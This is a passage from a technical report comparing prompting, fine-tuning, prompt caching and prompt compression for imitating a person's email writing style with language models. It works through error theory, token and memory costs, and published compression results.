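Here n is the number of examples, σ² is the variance of the noise in one example, and v is the amount of variation the model assigns to this direction. With v = 1 and σ² = 4, four examples get a weight w of 0.5 and 200 examples get 0.98. In an uncovered direction, v is 0, so w is 0 however many examples the prompt contains. The model therefore keeps its default, and the whole error remains.

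Fine-tuning can change the model in every direction. In an uncovered direction, it sets the model to the average of the examples, which has an error of σ²/n. Zhang and colleagues add another σ²/n for uncertainty in the fine-tuned model itself, for a total of 2σ²/n.

Suppose there is one covered and one uncovered direction. In the uncovered one, the average squared difference between the person's habit and the model's default, called τ, is 1. With the values above, a prior expectation of zero on average and the best possible settings for fine-tuning, the formulas give these errors:

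| Examples | Covered, prompting | Covered, fine-tuning | Uncovered, prompting | Uncovered, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With four examples, fine-tuning fits noise as if it were a habit, which makes the uncovered direction worse than leaving it unchanged would. With 200 examples, fine-tuning learns the habit almost perfectly, while the prompted model still can't use it.

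Fine-tuning always wins once nτ is at least 2σ², which here means eight examples. With fewer examples, it wins only if pretraining covers enough directions. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning can learn the directions that pretraining missed, but trying to learn them from a few noisy examples does harm. With four examples, fine-tuning loses 1.00 in each uncovered direction and gains only 0.05 in each covered one, so it needs at least 20 covered directions for every uncovered one.

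If some of a person's habits lie in uncovered directions, the theory fits the finding that style imitation stops improving after about five examples in a prompt. It also fits the success of fine-tuning on whole books. However, the theory's results depend on two strong assumptions. Setting v to 0 assumes complete certainty about things the model has never observed, when a Bayesian would normally be most uncertain about them. The theory also places no limit on how closely fine-tuning follows the examples in uncovered directions, whereas in practice people limit this by using small adapters and stopping early. Prompting may therefore adapt the model more in these directions, and fine-tuning less, than the theory assumes.

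Zhang and colleagues confirmed the main predictions by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on linear regression problems. The error from prompting levelled off, and which method did better depended on the number of examples. This shows that a real network can behave as the theory describes, but the experiment involved no writing, and nobody can yet list which features of a person's style count as covered.

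### Why the results disagree

The amount of text explains part of the difference, especially when measured in tokens rather than items. In LaMP's email task, the average user had 56 emails, but the adapter learned to write only the subject lines, which total roughly 400 tokens of the person's writing at about 7 tokens each. The tweet histories contain about 270 tokens, the paper titles 850 and the headlines 2,100, compared with 60,000 in the 200 emails.

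The books in the reader study were much longer still. The least expensive author's model cost $22 to train, which pays for about 880,000 tokens. If that price covers three passes through the author's books, they contained about 290,000 tokens, nearly five times as many as the emails. But readers' preference for the fine-tuned text did not clearly depend on the amount of training text across the 30 authors. Together with DITTO's results from seven texts, this suggests that fine-tuning needs a certain minimum amount of text and that more adds little. The 200 emails are probably above that minimum, but nobody has measured it.

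In the reader study, fine-tuning also used 583 times as many tokens as the prompts, according to Chakrabarty and Dhillon. A longer prompt might have produced better imitations, although adding more samples helped little in earlier tests with two to ten. The comparison by Shaikh and colleagues avoids this imbalance because both methods used the same seven texts.

The measures also favoured different methods. ROUGE scores rise when the output contains the right content words, which retrieved items can supply directly. In the reader study, every imitation of a passage followed the same summary, so knowing the author's usual subjects helped little and readers chose mainly by style. This difference alone could make retrieval look better on LaMP and fine-tuning look better to readers.

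However, the measure can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning can also score higher on ROUGE. On three of the LaMP writing tasks, *Weightless Fine-Tuning* found that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B for each author worked better on average than putting five excerpts in the prompt. On paper titles, fine-tuning scored 0.461 on ROUGE-1 and prompting scored 0.372.

Readers may also have preferred the fine-tuned passages for reasons other than their likeness to a particular author. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, experts were much less likely to choose those with high detection scores, partly because they contained more clichés. Training on any good novelist might remove those clichés and make the text seem closer to Atwood's. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test how well a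 model fine-tuned on one author imitates another, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from training on the author being imitated.

Differences between the base models may explain much of the remaining disagreement. FlanT5-XXL scored 0.478 on paper titles without personalisation, well above the 0.372 that Qwen3-8B reached with five excerpts. The two experiments may have used different test items, but such a large gap suggests that Qwen's titles differed from researchers' titles in general. Fine-tuning would then first teach Qwen how researchers usually write titles, before it learned anything about one user. OPPU separates these two effects better because it trains on other users first, and its personal adapters still improved paper titles.

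Chat models such as GPT-4o also have a strong default style from further training on human preferences. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that examples in a prompt can't fully override it. FlanT5 learned mainly from standard language tasks, many with short answers, so it probably had less of a default style to override. That would make adapters less useful for FlanT5 than for a modern chatbot. Salemi and Zamani could not check this because testing a second model would have taken too much computing time.

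Differences in the strength of the prompts don't explain the results, because prompting did better in the study with the weaker prompts. FlanT5's inputs were limited to 512 tokens and the average email was about 455 tokens long, so the prompt couldn't fit two average emails, let alone four, but retrieval still won. In the reader study, five doctoral students of English literature helped choose the 20 excerpts and write the style descriptions, yet experts rejected most of the results. A better instruction might have helped, as it did for Patel and colleagues.

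The authors' fame doesn't explain the results well either. Experts rejected the prompted imitations of famous authors, and prompting also did badly for the ordinary bloggers Sawant tested. Under the theory, prompting should have worked almost as well as fine-tuning for the famous authors, since pretraining probably included many of their books. Salemi and Zamani suggest that adapters help most with private texts the model hasn't seen, because their largest ROUGE gain from adapters was on private emails. If unfamiliar text were the main factor, fine-tuning on published novels should have helped little.

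Fine-tuning could still have worked better because the authors were famous. Both the prompts and the training examples named the author, so training may have brought out what GPT-4o had already learned about the author's style. It has no such knowledge of a private person's emails. In the email study, whose 16 participants were not famous authors, the advantage of ordinary fine-tuning over prompting was too small to be certain. A consistent style may matter more than fame. Gupta and Ishihara found that the best predictor of successful imitation was how similar the author's sample texts were to each other, while an unusual style did not reliably help.

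### Newer models

The reader study used models from 2024, and newer ones may follow examples better. Gupta and Ishihara found little sign of this when they tested prompting on models available in January 2026, but they did not test fine-tuning. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* compared both methods in 2026, but with models of only 8 billion parameters and texts no longer than a tweet. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a March 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages to human ones, though this is evidence about the quality of AI writing rather than its likeness to a particular person's.

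No blind reader study seems to have compared prompting with fine-tuning on a 2026 model. OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning makes such a study harder to run on its latest models, but researchers could use a large open-weight model instead. For the email writer, the most informative version would give both methods the same 200 emails and ask colleagues to choose between the replies. It would also include an adapter trained on a stranger's emails as a control.

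The two methods can also be combined by putting old emails in the prompt of a model that has a personal adapter. In the LaMP experiment, adding adapters to retrieval improved four of the seven tasks, but by no more than 0.005 on each task's main measure. Those adapters helped little on their own, so the combination might do better with an adapter trained on 60,000 tokens of emails.

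## How long can a prompt be, and what does it cost?

Old emails in the prompt take up part of the context window and add to the cost of every reply, even if the model also has a personal adapter. Space is no longer a problem for 200 emails (60,000 tokens), because the largest models can read about fifteen times as much at once. But cost can still be a problem, because the model has to process all the emails again for every reply unless the provider can reuse work from an earlier request.

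### Context windows and surcharges

Context windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then 1 million and even 10 million, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 2026, and has the same limits (TrustList, *GPT-6.2 Astra*). Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.1*). An input of 922,000 tokens can hold about 3,000 emails of 300 tokens each, though models don't always use such long inputs well.

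Prices can rise long before the context window is full. If a request to GPT-6.2 Astra has more than 272,000 input tokens, all its input and cached tokens cost twice as much and all its output tokens cost one and a half times as much. At the standard price of $8 per million input tokens, a prompt of exactly 272,000 tokens costs $2.18, and one more token raises that to $4.35. The email writer would reach this threshold with about 900 emails. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives the same threshold for the standard prices of three cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol.

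Anthropic had a similar surcharge in October 2025. Input to Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million tokens, but $6 in requests with more than 200,000 input tokens. In September 2026, Anthropic listed the same prices for Claude Mythos 5.1 at every prompt length, so the surcharge seems to have gone, at least for that model.

### How much computation a long prompt takes

During prefill, the model multiplies each token's vectors by its weight matrices. This takes one multiplication and one addition for almost every parameter, or about 2 operations per parameter per token. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 7.6 billion parameters, that is about 15 billion operations per token.

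Attention adds a second term. In each layer, comparing queries with keys takes about 2d operations per pair of tokens, where d is the combined length of the query vectors (3,584 for this model), and adding up the weighted values takes as many again. A prompt of n tokens contains about n²/2 pairs. With P parameters and L layers, the total is

operations ≈ 2Pn + 2Ldn²

The first term doubles when the prompt becomes twice as long, while the second quadruples. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in trillions of operations:

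| Old emails in the prompt | Tokens | Parameter term | Attention term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| 200 | 60,000 | 912 | 723 | 1,635 |
| 400 | 120,000 | 1,824 | 2,890 | 4,714 |

With four emails, attention accounts for little of the computation. At about 76,000 tokens, it takes as much computation as everything else combined. Using all 200 emails instead of four makes the prompt 50 times as long but takes 88 times as many operations. A graphics processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would take about 4 seconds to process the 200 emails and 0.05 seconds to process four.

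These figures assume that every token attends to all earlier ones. Some newer designs replace part or all of this attention with methods whose computation grows only in proportion to the prompt's length. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the dimensions of their leading models, so the same calculation isn't possible for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

During decoding, attention to the 60,000 stored tokens adds 24 billion operations per new token to Qwen2.5-7B's usual 15 billion. Reading from memory usually limits decoding speed more than arithmetic does, so the size of the KV cache matters more than the number of operations.

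### How large the KV cache is

For every token, the model stores one key and one value in each layer and for each KV head, which is a part of the attention mechanism with its own keys and values. The size per token is therefore

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, 4 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and it normally uses two bytes per number:

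2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes, or 56 KiB per token

The keys and values for the 60,000 tokens of old emails take up 3.4 GB of memory. They would take up seven times as much if each of the model's 28 query heads per layer had its own keys and values.

The same emails take up very different amounts of space in different forms. The plain-text size is based on Anthropic's rule of thumb of about four characters per token for English.

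| Form | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.24 MB | 0.24 TB |
| LoRA adapter, rank 8 on two matrices per layer | 5 MB | 5 TB |
| KV cache | 3,440 MB | 3,440 TB |

Although the KV cache contains no information about the person that isn't in the emails, it is about 14,000 times as large as the text because it stores 28,672 numbers for each token.

The memory needed for long prompts limits how many people can use a server at once. A graphics processor with 80 GB of memory has about 65 GB left after loading the model, which is enough for the full histories of 18 people. If each prompt contained only four old emails, there would be room for hundreds of people.

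Long prompts also slow down generation. At each decoding step, the processor reads the model's 15 GB of parameters once for all users, but it reads each user's cache separately. With 18 users' full histories in the prompts, it reads 77 GB per step, compared with about 16 GB if each prompt had four old emails. Eighteen personal adapters would add less than 0.1 GB.

### Prompt caching

If a person answers several messages in a row, each prompt includes the same 200 old emails. Prompt caching lets the provider process them only once. The server keeps the KV cache after the first request. If the next prompt begins with the same tokens, the server loads their stored keys and values and runs prefill only on the rest. The model still writes a new reply, since the cache contains no output.

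For Qwen2.5-7B, reading a new 300-token message after 60,000 cached tokens takes about 12 trillion operations, less than 1% of the number needed to reprocess the whole prompt. The server also has to load the 3.4 GB cache, which takes 0.14 seconds at 25 GB per second, compared with 4 seconds to recompute it.

The match has to be exact from the first token onwards. A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so a change to one old email makes the stored entries for everything after it unusable. If the prompt begins with today's date, tomorrow's prompt can't reuse any of the emails that follow. A better order is:

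1. the company's general instructions, which are the same for all users
2. the person's old emails, with the oldest first
3. the incoming message and the request to answer it.

With this order, a newly sent email goes at the end of the second part, so the cached entries for all the earlier emails remain valid. Deleting the fourteenth email would mean processing the 186 emails after it again.

For its models since GPT-5.6, OpenAI caches only beginnings of at least 1,024 tokens. Developers can choose how long the provider must keep them:

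| Minimum lifetime | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.25 times the input price | 0.1 or 0.05 times the input price, depending on the model |
| 12 hours | 2.5 times the input price | the same |

The write price replaces the normal input price. Each read extends the 30-minute lifetime to at least 30 minutes from that moment, but doesn't restart the 12-hour period. In September 2026, Anthropic offered lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, at 1.25 and 2 times the input price for Claude Mythos 5.1. The five-minute lifetime may run out if somebody stops to think between emails.

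Storage needs partly explain the time limits, because keeping one user's 3.4 GB ready for days would take up as much space as adapters for nearly 700 people.

Caching can also make the first reply start sooner if the mail program has OpenAI process the old emails in advance, for example when the person opens the inbox. But if a company serves many people through one account, someone could submit guesses about another user's prompt and learn from a cache hit that a guess was right. Giving each user a separate cache key helps prevent this.

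### What one user would pay

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached tokens and $10 per million tokens for a 30-minute cache write. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same input price and a read price of $0.20. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* compares more companies. At these prices, the 60,000 tokens of old emails cost:

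| Model | No caching | Cache write | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.48 | $0.60 | $0.024 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.12 | $0.15 | $0.006 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.48 | $0.60 | $0.012 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $0.24 | $0.24 | $0.012 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.018 | no separate price | $0.0004 |

GPT-6 Astra had the same prices in September, so moving to its successor in November cut the cost of a cached history by 60%. A 300-token reply from GPT-6.2 Astra costs $0.012, not counting any reasoning the model does first. Reading the old emails without caching costs 40 times as much.

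Caching saves money if one write and the later reads cost less than processing the emails every time. For N requests within the cache's lifetime, with a write price of w and a read price of r as multiples of the input price, the condition is

w + (N − 1)r < N

For GPT-6.2 Astra with a 30-minute cache, w is 1.25 and r is 0.05. Relative to the cost of sending the prompt once without caching, one request costs 1.25 with caching instead of 1, and two cost 1.30 instead of 2, so caching saves money from the second request. With a 12-hour cache, two requests cost 2.55 instead of 2, and three cost 2.60 instead of 3, so it saves money from the third.

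How much a person saves depends on when they write. These are the daily costs of the old emails with GPT-6.2 Astra, assuming that unused entries expire at the end of their minimum lifetime:

| Replies in one day | No caching | 30-minute cache | 12-hour cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten in one sitting | $4.80 | $0.82 | $1.42 |
| Ten, an hour apart | $4.80 | $6.00 | $1.42 |
| One | $0.48 | $0.60 | $1.20 |

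If replies are an hour apart, the 30-minute cache expires before each new request, and the person pays the higher write price ten times. OpenAI turns caching on by default, so a program for occasional writers should switch it off or at least check whether it saves money. Someone who can wait for a draft can use batch processing, which returns results later at half the standard price, according to TrustList.

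### Retrieval and short prompts

Caching saves little when a system retrieves different emails for each request, because the prompt stops matching the cached one at the first email that differs. Putting the same four emails in a different order also breaks the match. But four emails contain only 1,200 tokens, which cost less than one cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. For ten replies a day over 22 working days, retrieved emails would cost about $2, while the full history would cost about $31 with a 12-hour cache and about $106 without caching.

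Low prices for cache reads have narrowed the cost gap between retrieving a few emails and including all 200. Reading all 200 (60,000 tokens) from GPT-6.2 Astra's cache costs as much as processing ten new ones (3,000 tokens). With Claude Fable 5.2, it costs as much as processing five. Anthropic charged 10% of the input price for cache reads in October 2025, but charges 2.5% for Fable 5.2. Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that OpenAI also cut its price for cached tokens by more than its other prices. For somebody who writes many emails in one sitting, price is no longer a strong argument against including all 200. The better argument is that nobody has shown that using more than about 20 examples improves the imitation of style.

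A fixed set of examples can be cached too, and the 1,024-token minimum then has an odd effect. Suppose the program puts the same single email of 300 tokens in ten prompts within half an hour. The email is too short to cache, so the person pays for 3,000 input tokens. Four fixed emails are long enough. One write and nine reads of their 1,200 tokens cost as much as

1,200 × (1.25 + 9 × 0.05) = 2,040 input tokens

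Four examples are therefore about a third cheaper than one. OpenAI gives a general rule for such cases. Extending a shorter beginning to the minimum of M tokens saves money if its original length is more than

M × (r + (w − r)/N)

For ten requests to GPT-6.2 Astra, the limit is 174 tokens. The money involved is less than a cent for one person over ten replies, but a company with a million users might notice it. The provider could cache the five or so emails that seem to give most of the stylistic benefit. To include relevant content as well, a program could add retrieved emails after the cached ones.

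### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Fine-tuning costs money up front, after which prompts no longer need to include the old emails. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, but its listed prices for GPT-4.1 can be compared with the cost of prompting the same model. Three training passes through the 200 emails cost $4.50, at $25 per million tokens.

OpenAI's *Pricing* from September 2026 lists the unmodified GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens. Including the 200 emails therefore costs $0.12 per prompt without caching and $0.03 with it. Training costs about as much as 38 uncached prompts or 150 cached ones.

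The fine-tuned model is also more expensive to use, at $3 instead of $2 per million input tokens and $12 instead of $8 per million output tokens. For an incoming message and a reply of 300 tokens each, the difference is $0.0015. This changes the break-even points only slightly, except when the alternative is a short prompt:

| Alternative to fine-tuning | Cost of old emails per reply | Saving per reply with fine-tuning | Replies to recover $4.50 |
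|---|---|---|---|
| 200 emails, no caching | $0.12 | $0.1185 | 38 |
| 200 emails, cached | $0.03 | $0.0285 | 158 |
| Four retrieved emails | $0.0024 | $0.0009 | 5,000 |

At ten replies a day, fine-tuning would take 500 days to become cheaper than including four retrieved emails in each prompt. Adding the incoming messages to the training data, at about 300 tokens each, would raise the training cost to $9 and double all three break-even points. When a short prompt works nearly as well, the stronger reason to fine-tune would be to imitate the person's style more closely, rather than to save money.

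Cheaper caching has made the comparison even less favourable to fine-tuning. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same input price as GPT-4.1, but its cached tokens cost only $0.10 per million. At that price, $4.50 would cover 750 reads of the full history from the cache, not counting the cost of writing to the cache.

These break-even points reflect OpenAI's pricing as much as the computation. GPT-4.1's training price is 12.5 times its input price, but training a LoRA adapter takes about twice as many operations per token as reading a prompt, roughly 4 per parameter instead of 2. The training program also processes each email separately, so the attention term stays small.

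Someone who runs Qwen2.5-7B on their own hardware needs about 5,500 trillion operations to train an adapter with three passes through the 200 emails, and 1,635 trillion to read them all in one prompt. Without caching, the model rereads the emails for every reply, so the adapter saves computation from the fourth reply. If the KV cache stays in memory, the adapter saves computation only after about 270 replies, but the machine has to hold 3.4 GB for that person the whole time.

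## Can a prompt be cut to fewer tokens without losing performance?

Besides retrieving fewer emails, caching them or training an adapter on them, a program can shorten the emails themselves. At a compression ratio of 10, meaning ten original tokens for each token kept, the 60,000 tokens of old emails become 6,000. Papers report ratios from about 2 to 480, often with little loss, but "loss" can refer to three things:

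- the model's output changes at all
- the model's score on one particular task falls
- the score falls on some later request that nobody knew about when compressing the prompt.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) compressed short instructions into a single vector. On instructions that people had written for the test, one of the paper's models did almost as well as with the full text, but only about 10% of the outputs were identical to those from the full text. For email replies, different wording is harmless if it still sounds like the person, but most of the scores below don't measure whether it does.

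### Deleting predictable words

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLMLingua*, delete the words that a small language model finds easiest to predict, on the assumption that the large model can do without them. Suppose the prompt contains 100 tokens of instructions, the 200 old emails and a new message of 300 tokens, and the target ratio is 10. With their settings, the program would work as follows:

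1. It keeps 85% of the instructions and 90% of the new message, because errors there would do the most damage. This leaves 5,685 tokens for the old emails.
2. The small model reads each old email and computes its perplexity, the exponential of the average −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. The program keeps the least predictable emails until they fill twice the available space. Here that means keeping 37 emails and discarding 163.
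3. The program divides the remaining text into segments of 100 tokens. The small model computes p for each token in a segment, taking into account what the program kept of the earlier segments.
4. The program deletes the most predictable tokens in each segment. To reach the target, it has to remove about half of the text that is left.

The fourth step is easiest to see on a few words. Suppose an old email contains "Thanks for the draft. I am in Lisbon on Thursday." and the program has to cut these 12 tokens to four. With invented but plausible probabilities, the result is:

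| Token | Probability p | −ln p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 0.002 | 6.2 | keep |
| draft | 0.01 | 4.6 | keep |
| Thanks, Thursday | 0.05 | 3.0 | keep |
| am, in | 0.1 | 2.3 | delete |
| I, on | 0.2 | 1.6 | delete |
| both full stops | 0.5 | 0.7 | delete |
| the | 0.4 | 0.9 | delete |
| for | 0.7 | 0.4 | delete |

The large model then receives "Thanks draft Lisbon Thursday". It can probably infer what happened, but not whether the person wrote "I am" or "I'm".

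Jiang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The prompts contained worked examples, which the program compressed:

| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | BIG-Bench Hard: tokens | BIG-Bench Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, uncompressed | 2,366 | 78.9% | 774 | 70.1% |
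| One, uncompressed | 422 | 77.1% | 284 | 69.6% |
| Compressed, mild | 446 | 79.1% | 288 | 70.1% |
| Compressed, medium | 171 | 77.4% | 171 | 61.6% |
| Compressed, strong | 117 | 77.3% | 110 | 56.9% |
| None | 11 | 48.8% | 16 | 32.3% |

The well-known claim of 20-fold compression with little loss comes from results on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, performance fell 13 points at only 7-fold compression. At the mild compression setting, deleting words was barely better than keeping one whole example, which takes no extra computation.

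Rewriting the examples worked less well than deleting words from them. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 write shorter versions, accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was about 27%, lower than with no examples. They suggest that the rewritten versions left out crucial steps. A user profile also shortens examples by rewriting them, though it is meant to preserve the user's habits rather than reasoning.

Later methods train a network to choose the tokens. LLMLingua-2 learned from prompts that GPT-4 had compressed, as *Lossless Token Sequence Compression via Meta-Tokens* (2025) explains. Chung, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Selection-p*, instead trained a model to keep the tokens that best help it predict the rest of a text. They compared these methods on nine classification tasks, with about 750 tokens of examples and a ratio of 10:

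| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, uncompressed | 68.2% |
| Selection-p | 67.4% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 62.3% |
| LLMLingua, token deletion only | 62.2% |
| A tenth of the examples, uncompressed | 62.3% |
| None | 56.2% |

Neither version of LLMLingua did better than keeping a tenth of the examples. Selection-p lost less than a point on average across nine tasks, but accuracy fell on six of them, by as much as 12 points, and rose by 19 points on another, where accuracy before compression was lower than with no examples. Selection-p also lost more when its output was given to another model. GPT-3.5's accuracy at sorting bank enquiries into 77 categories fell from 74.2% to 62.9% at a compression ratio of only 3.

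Kummer, Jurkschat and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression in the Wild*, found similar differences between tasks with LLMLingua-2. Summaries of long documents stayed about as good at compression ratios of up to 5.7. On two classification tasks with examples in the prompt, performance fell by up to 52%, probably because LLMLingua-2 had deleted the words that indicated the categories. On two other tasks, compressing the examples did little harm, but neither did removing them altogether.

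### What shorter text saves

Jiang and colleagues reported that LLMLingua made responses 1.7 to 5.7 times as fast. Kummer and colleagues ran more than 30,000 tests and found a speed gain of at most 18%, and only when the prompt length, compression ratio and hardware were well matched. Compression itself takes time. On a data-centre graphics processor, LLMLingua-2 needed up to about three seconds for 48,000 tokens, while the original LLMLingua needed 21 seconds at a compression ratio of 1.5. Well-optimised servers process long prompts so quickly that the time spent compressing them often cancelled out the gain. Kummer and colleagues found no reliable gain with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

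These tests compressed the prompt for every request. The 200 old emails rarely change, so a program could compress them once and reuse the result, or it could cache the full emails. With GPT-6.2 Astra, sending 6,000 compressed tokens without caching costs $0.048, twice as much as reading all 60,000 from the cache. Without caching, the compressed text therefore has to be more than 20 times shorter than the original to cost less than reading the full emails from the cache. Reading the 6,000 compressed tokens from the cache would cost $0.0024.

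### Gist tokens

Soft tokens can each hold more information than a word because they aren't limited to the model's vocabulary. But they don't work with a service that accepts only text.

Mu and colleagues create soft tokens by changing which tokens can attend to which. They insert one or more artificial "gist" tokens between the instruction and the rest of the prompt. Applied to old emails, the rule would be:

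| Token being processed | Tokens it can attend to |
|---|---|
| A word in the old emails | earlier words in the old emails |
| A gist token | the old emails and earlier gist tokens |
| A word in the request or reply | the gist tokens and earlier words in the request and reply |

During training, the model must produce the right reply, but the reply's tokens can't attend to the emails directly. They can get information from the emails only through the keys and values of the gist tokens, so the model learns to store what it needs there. Adding this restriction takes about ten lines of code. After training, the model can compress a new prompt in one pass, and the server then keeps only the gist tokens' part of the KV cache.

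Mu and colleagues tested gist tokens on LLaMA-7B and FLAN-T5-XXL. They replaced instructions averaging 26 tokens with a single gist token, a compression ratio of 26. ChatGPT then compared the outputs with those of a model that saw the full instruction, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. On instructions written by people, the gist version of LLaMA won 45.8% of comparisons and that of FLAN-T5 won 42.5%. When humans judged, the win rates were 52.3% for LLaMA and 40.6% for FLAN-T5. The gist models sometimes lost the exact wording of an instruction, as when one answered "Culture" although the category listed was "Arts & Culture".

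Gisting reduced the number of operations by 40%, but FLAN-T5 ran only 4.2% faster and LLaMA 6.8% faster, mainly because reading the model's parameters from memory takes up much of each step, however short the prompt is. These figures compare gisting with processing the full instruction again each time. Compared with ordinary caching of the full instruction, gisting saved LLaMA only 0.11% of operations and 1.0% of the time. Even 2,000 cached tokens add only about 10% to the operations for a new token, so removing 25 of them saves very little computation.

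The larger benefit is memory, since a server can keep 26 times as many compressed instructions in the same space. Gisting would also save more time on 60,000 tokens of old emails, if it worked on texts that long.

### Soft tokens for longer texts

AutoCompressors, also from 2023, process a text in segments. The model turns the first segment into a few summary vectors, then reads the second segment with those vectors in front of it and produces more, and so on. Anything the vectors for one segment leave out is unavailable from then on. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, an AutoCompressor that compressed 750 tokens of examples averaged 64.7% on the nine classification tasks, compared with 68.2% for the full examples. It scored 65.2% when it compressed only 250 tokens, so the additional examples did not improve its score.

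ICAE (in-context autoencoder) leaves the main model unchanged, unlike gist tokens and AutoCompressors. A copy of the model with a LoRA adapter compresses the text into a few vectors, which the original model reads in place of the text. The adapter first learns to produce vectors that let the original model reproduce the text, and then vectors that let it answer questions. *500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) uses the same design but gives the original model the compressed tokens' keys and values from every layer, which hold more information than one vector per token.

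500xCompressor and ICAE were each used to compress passages of up to about 500 tokens into 16, 4 or 1, and Llama 3 8B then answered five sets of questions using the compressed passages. With the full passages, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 61.4. With 16 compressed tokens, it fell to 45.3 for 500xCompressor and 44.5 for ICAE. With one token, it fell to 39.0 for 500xCompressor and 25.7 for ICAE. The "500x" refers to the compression ratio, which reached 480, but the model did not work normally at that ratio. Compression also changed the wording when the model reproduced a 96-token passage from four compressed tokens. With 500xCompressor, "Kato complexes" became "Kato modules", and with ICAE, "reciprocity sheaf" became "sheaf reciprocity". Similar errors could also change a person's usual phrases.

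Petrov, Sandler and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting*, investigated why gist tokens do badly on longer texts. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on six datasets, with texts averaging from 20 to 3,475 tokens. On all but the dataset with the shortest texts, gisting did noticeably worse than the full text even at a ratio of 1, with as many gist tokens as original tokens. The model failed even though it only had to copy the text. On two datasets, gisting did almost as badly as a model that hadn't seen the text.

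Petrov and colleagues identify three problems:

- Information arrives one layer late. A gist token has to collect information in one layer before later tokens can use it in the next.
- The same parameters have to learn to compress the text and to answer questions about it.
- Each gist token can attend to the whole text, and the model has difficulty learning to restrict each one to its own part.

Fixing only the delay helped very little. A much simpler method, averaging the internal vectors of every few neighbouring tokens, made about half as many errors as gisting on three of the datasets. Petrov and colleagues propose GistPool, which spreads the gist tokens evenly through the text, limits each to the part near it, uses separate parameters for compression and removes the delay.

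Averaging also works at a much larger scale. In *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026) paired a 0.6-billion-parameter encoder with a 4-billion-parameter main model. The encoder reads a text in windows of 1,024 tokens. At a compression ratio of 16, the program averages the encoder's output vectors in blocks of 16 and converts each average into one soft token for the main model. The 200 old emails would take 59 windows and become 3,750 soft tokens.

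The researchers trained three Latent Context Language Models (LCLMs), with compression ratios of 4, 8 and 16, on nearly 400 billion tokens. The training texts alternated between compressed and ordinary passages, and in some exercises the model had to reproduce a compressed text exactly. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, the LCLM with a ratio of 4 scored higher than the original 4-billion-parameter model with the full text, and produced its first token six times as fast. With 64,000 tokens of medical records, the LCLM with a ratio of 16 started answering after 0.21 seconds and got 66% of questions right. A 0.6-billion-parameter model that read the records uncompressed took 0.97 seconds and got 33% right.

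At a compression ratio of 16, the model had more trouble finding one exact detail in a long text. Accuracy improved substantially when it could use a tool to reopen any 1,024-token segment in full. An email program could likewise let the model skim all 200 emails in compressed form and then read three or four word for word.

These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't rank the methods:

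| Method | Compression ratio | Test | Full text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gist token, LLaMA-7B | 26 | Short instructions (share of wins) | 50% | 45.8% |
| AutoCompressor | 10 | Classification from examples (accuracy) | 68.2% | 64.7% |
| ICAE | about 30 | Questions about a passage (F1) | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| 500xCompressor | about 30 | Questions about a passage (F1) | 61.4 | 45.3 |
| 500xCompressor | up to 480 | Questions about a passage (F1) | 61.4 | 39.0 |
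| LCLM | 16 | Maths, compressing the model's own earlier reasoning (accuracy) | 92.5% | 90.5% |

### How far compression can go in principle

Nagle, Girish and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression*, treat prompt compression as a trade-off between rate and distortion. The rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, averaged over prompts. The distortion is the average error in the model's answers. For each rate R, the function D*(R) gives the smallest distortion that any compressor could achieve.

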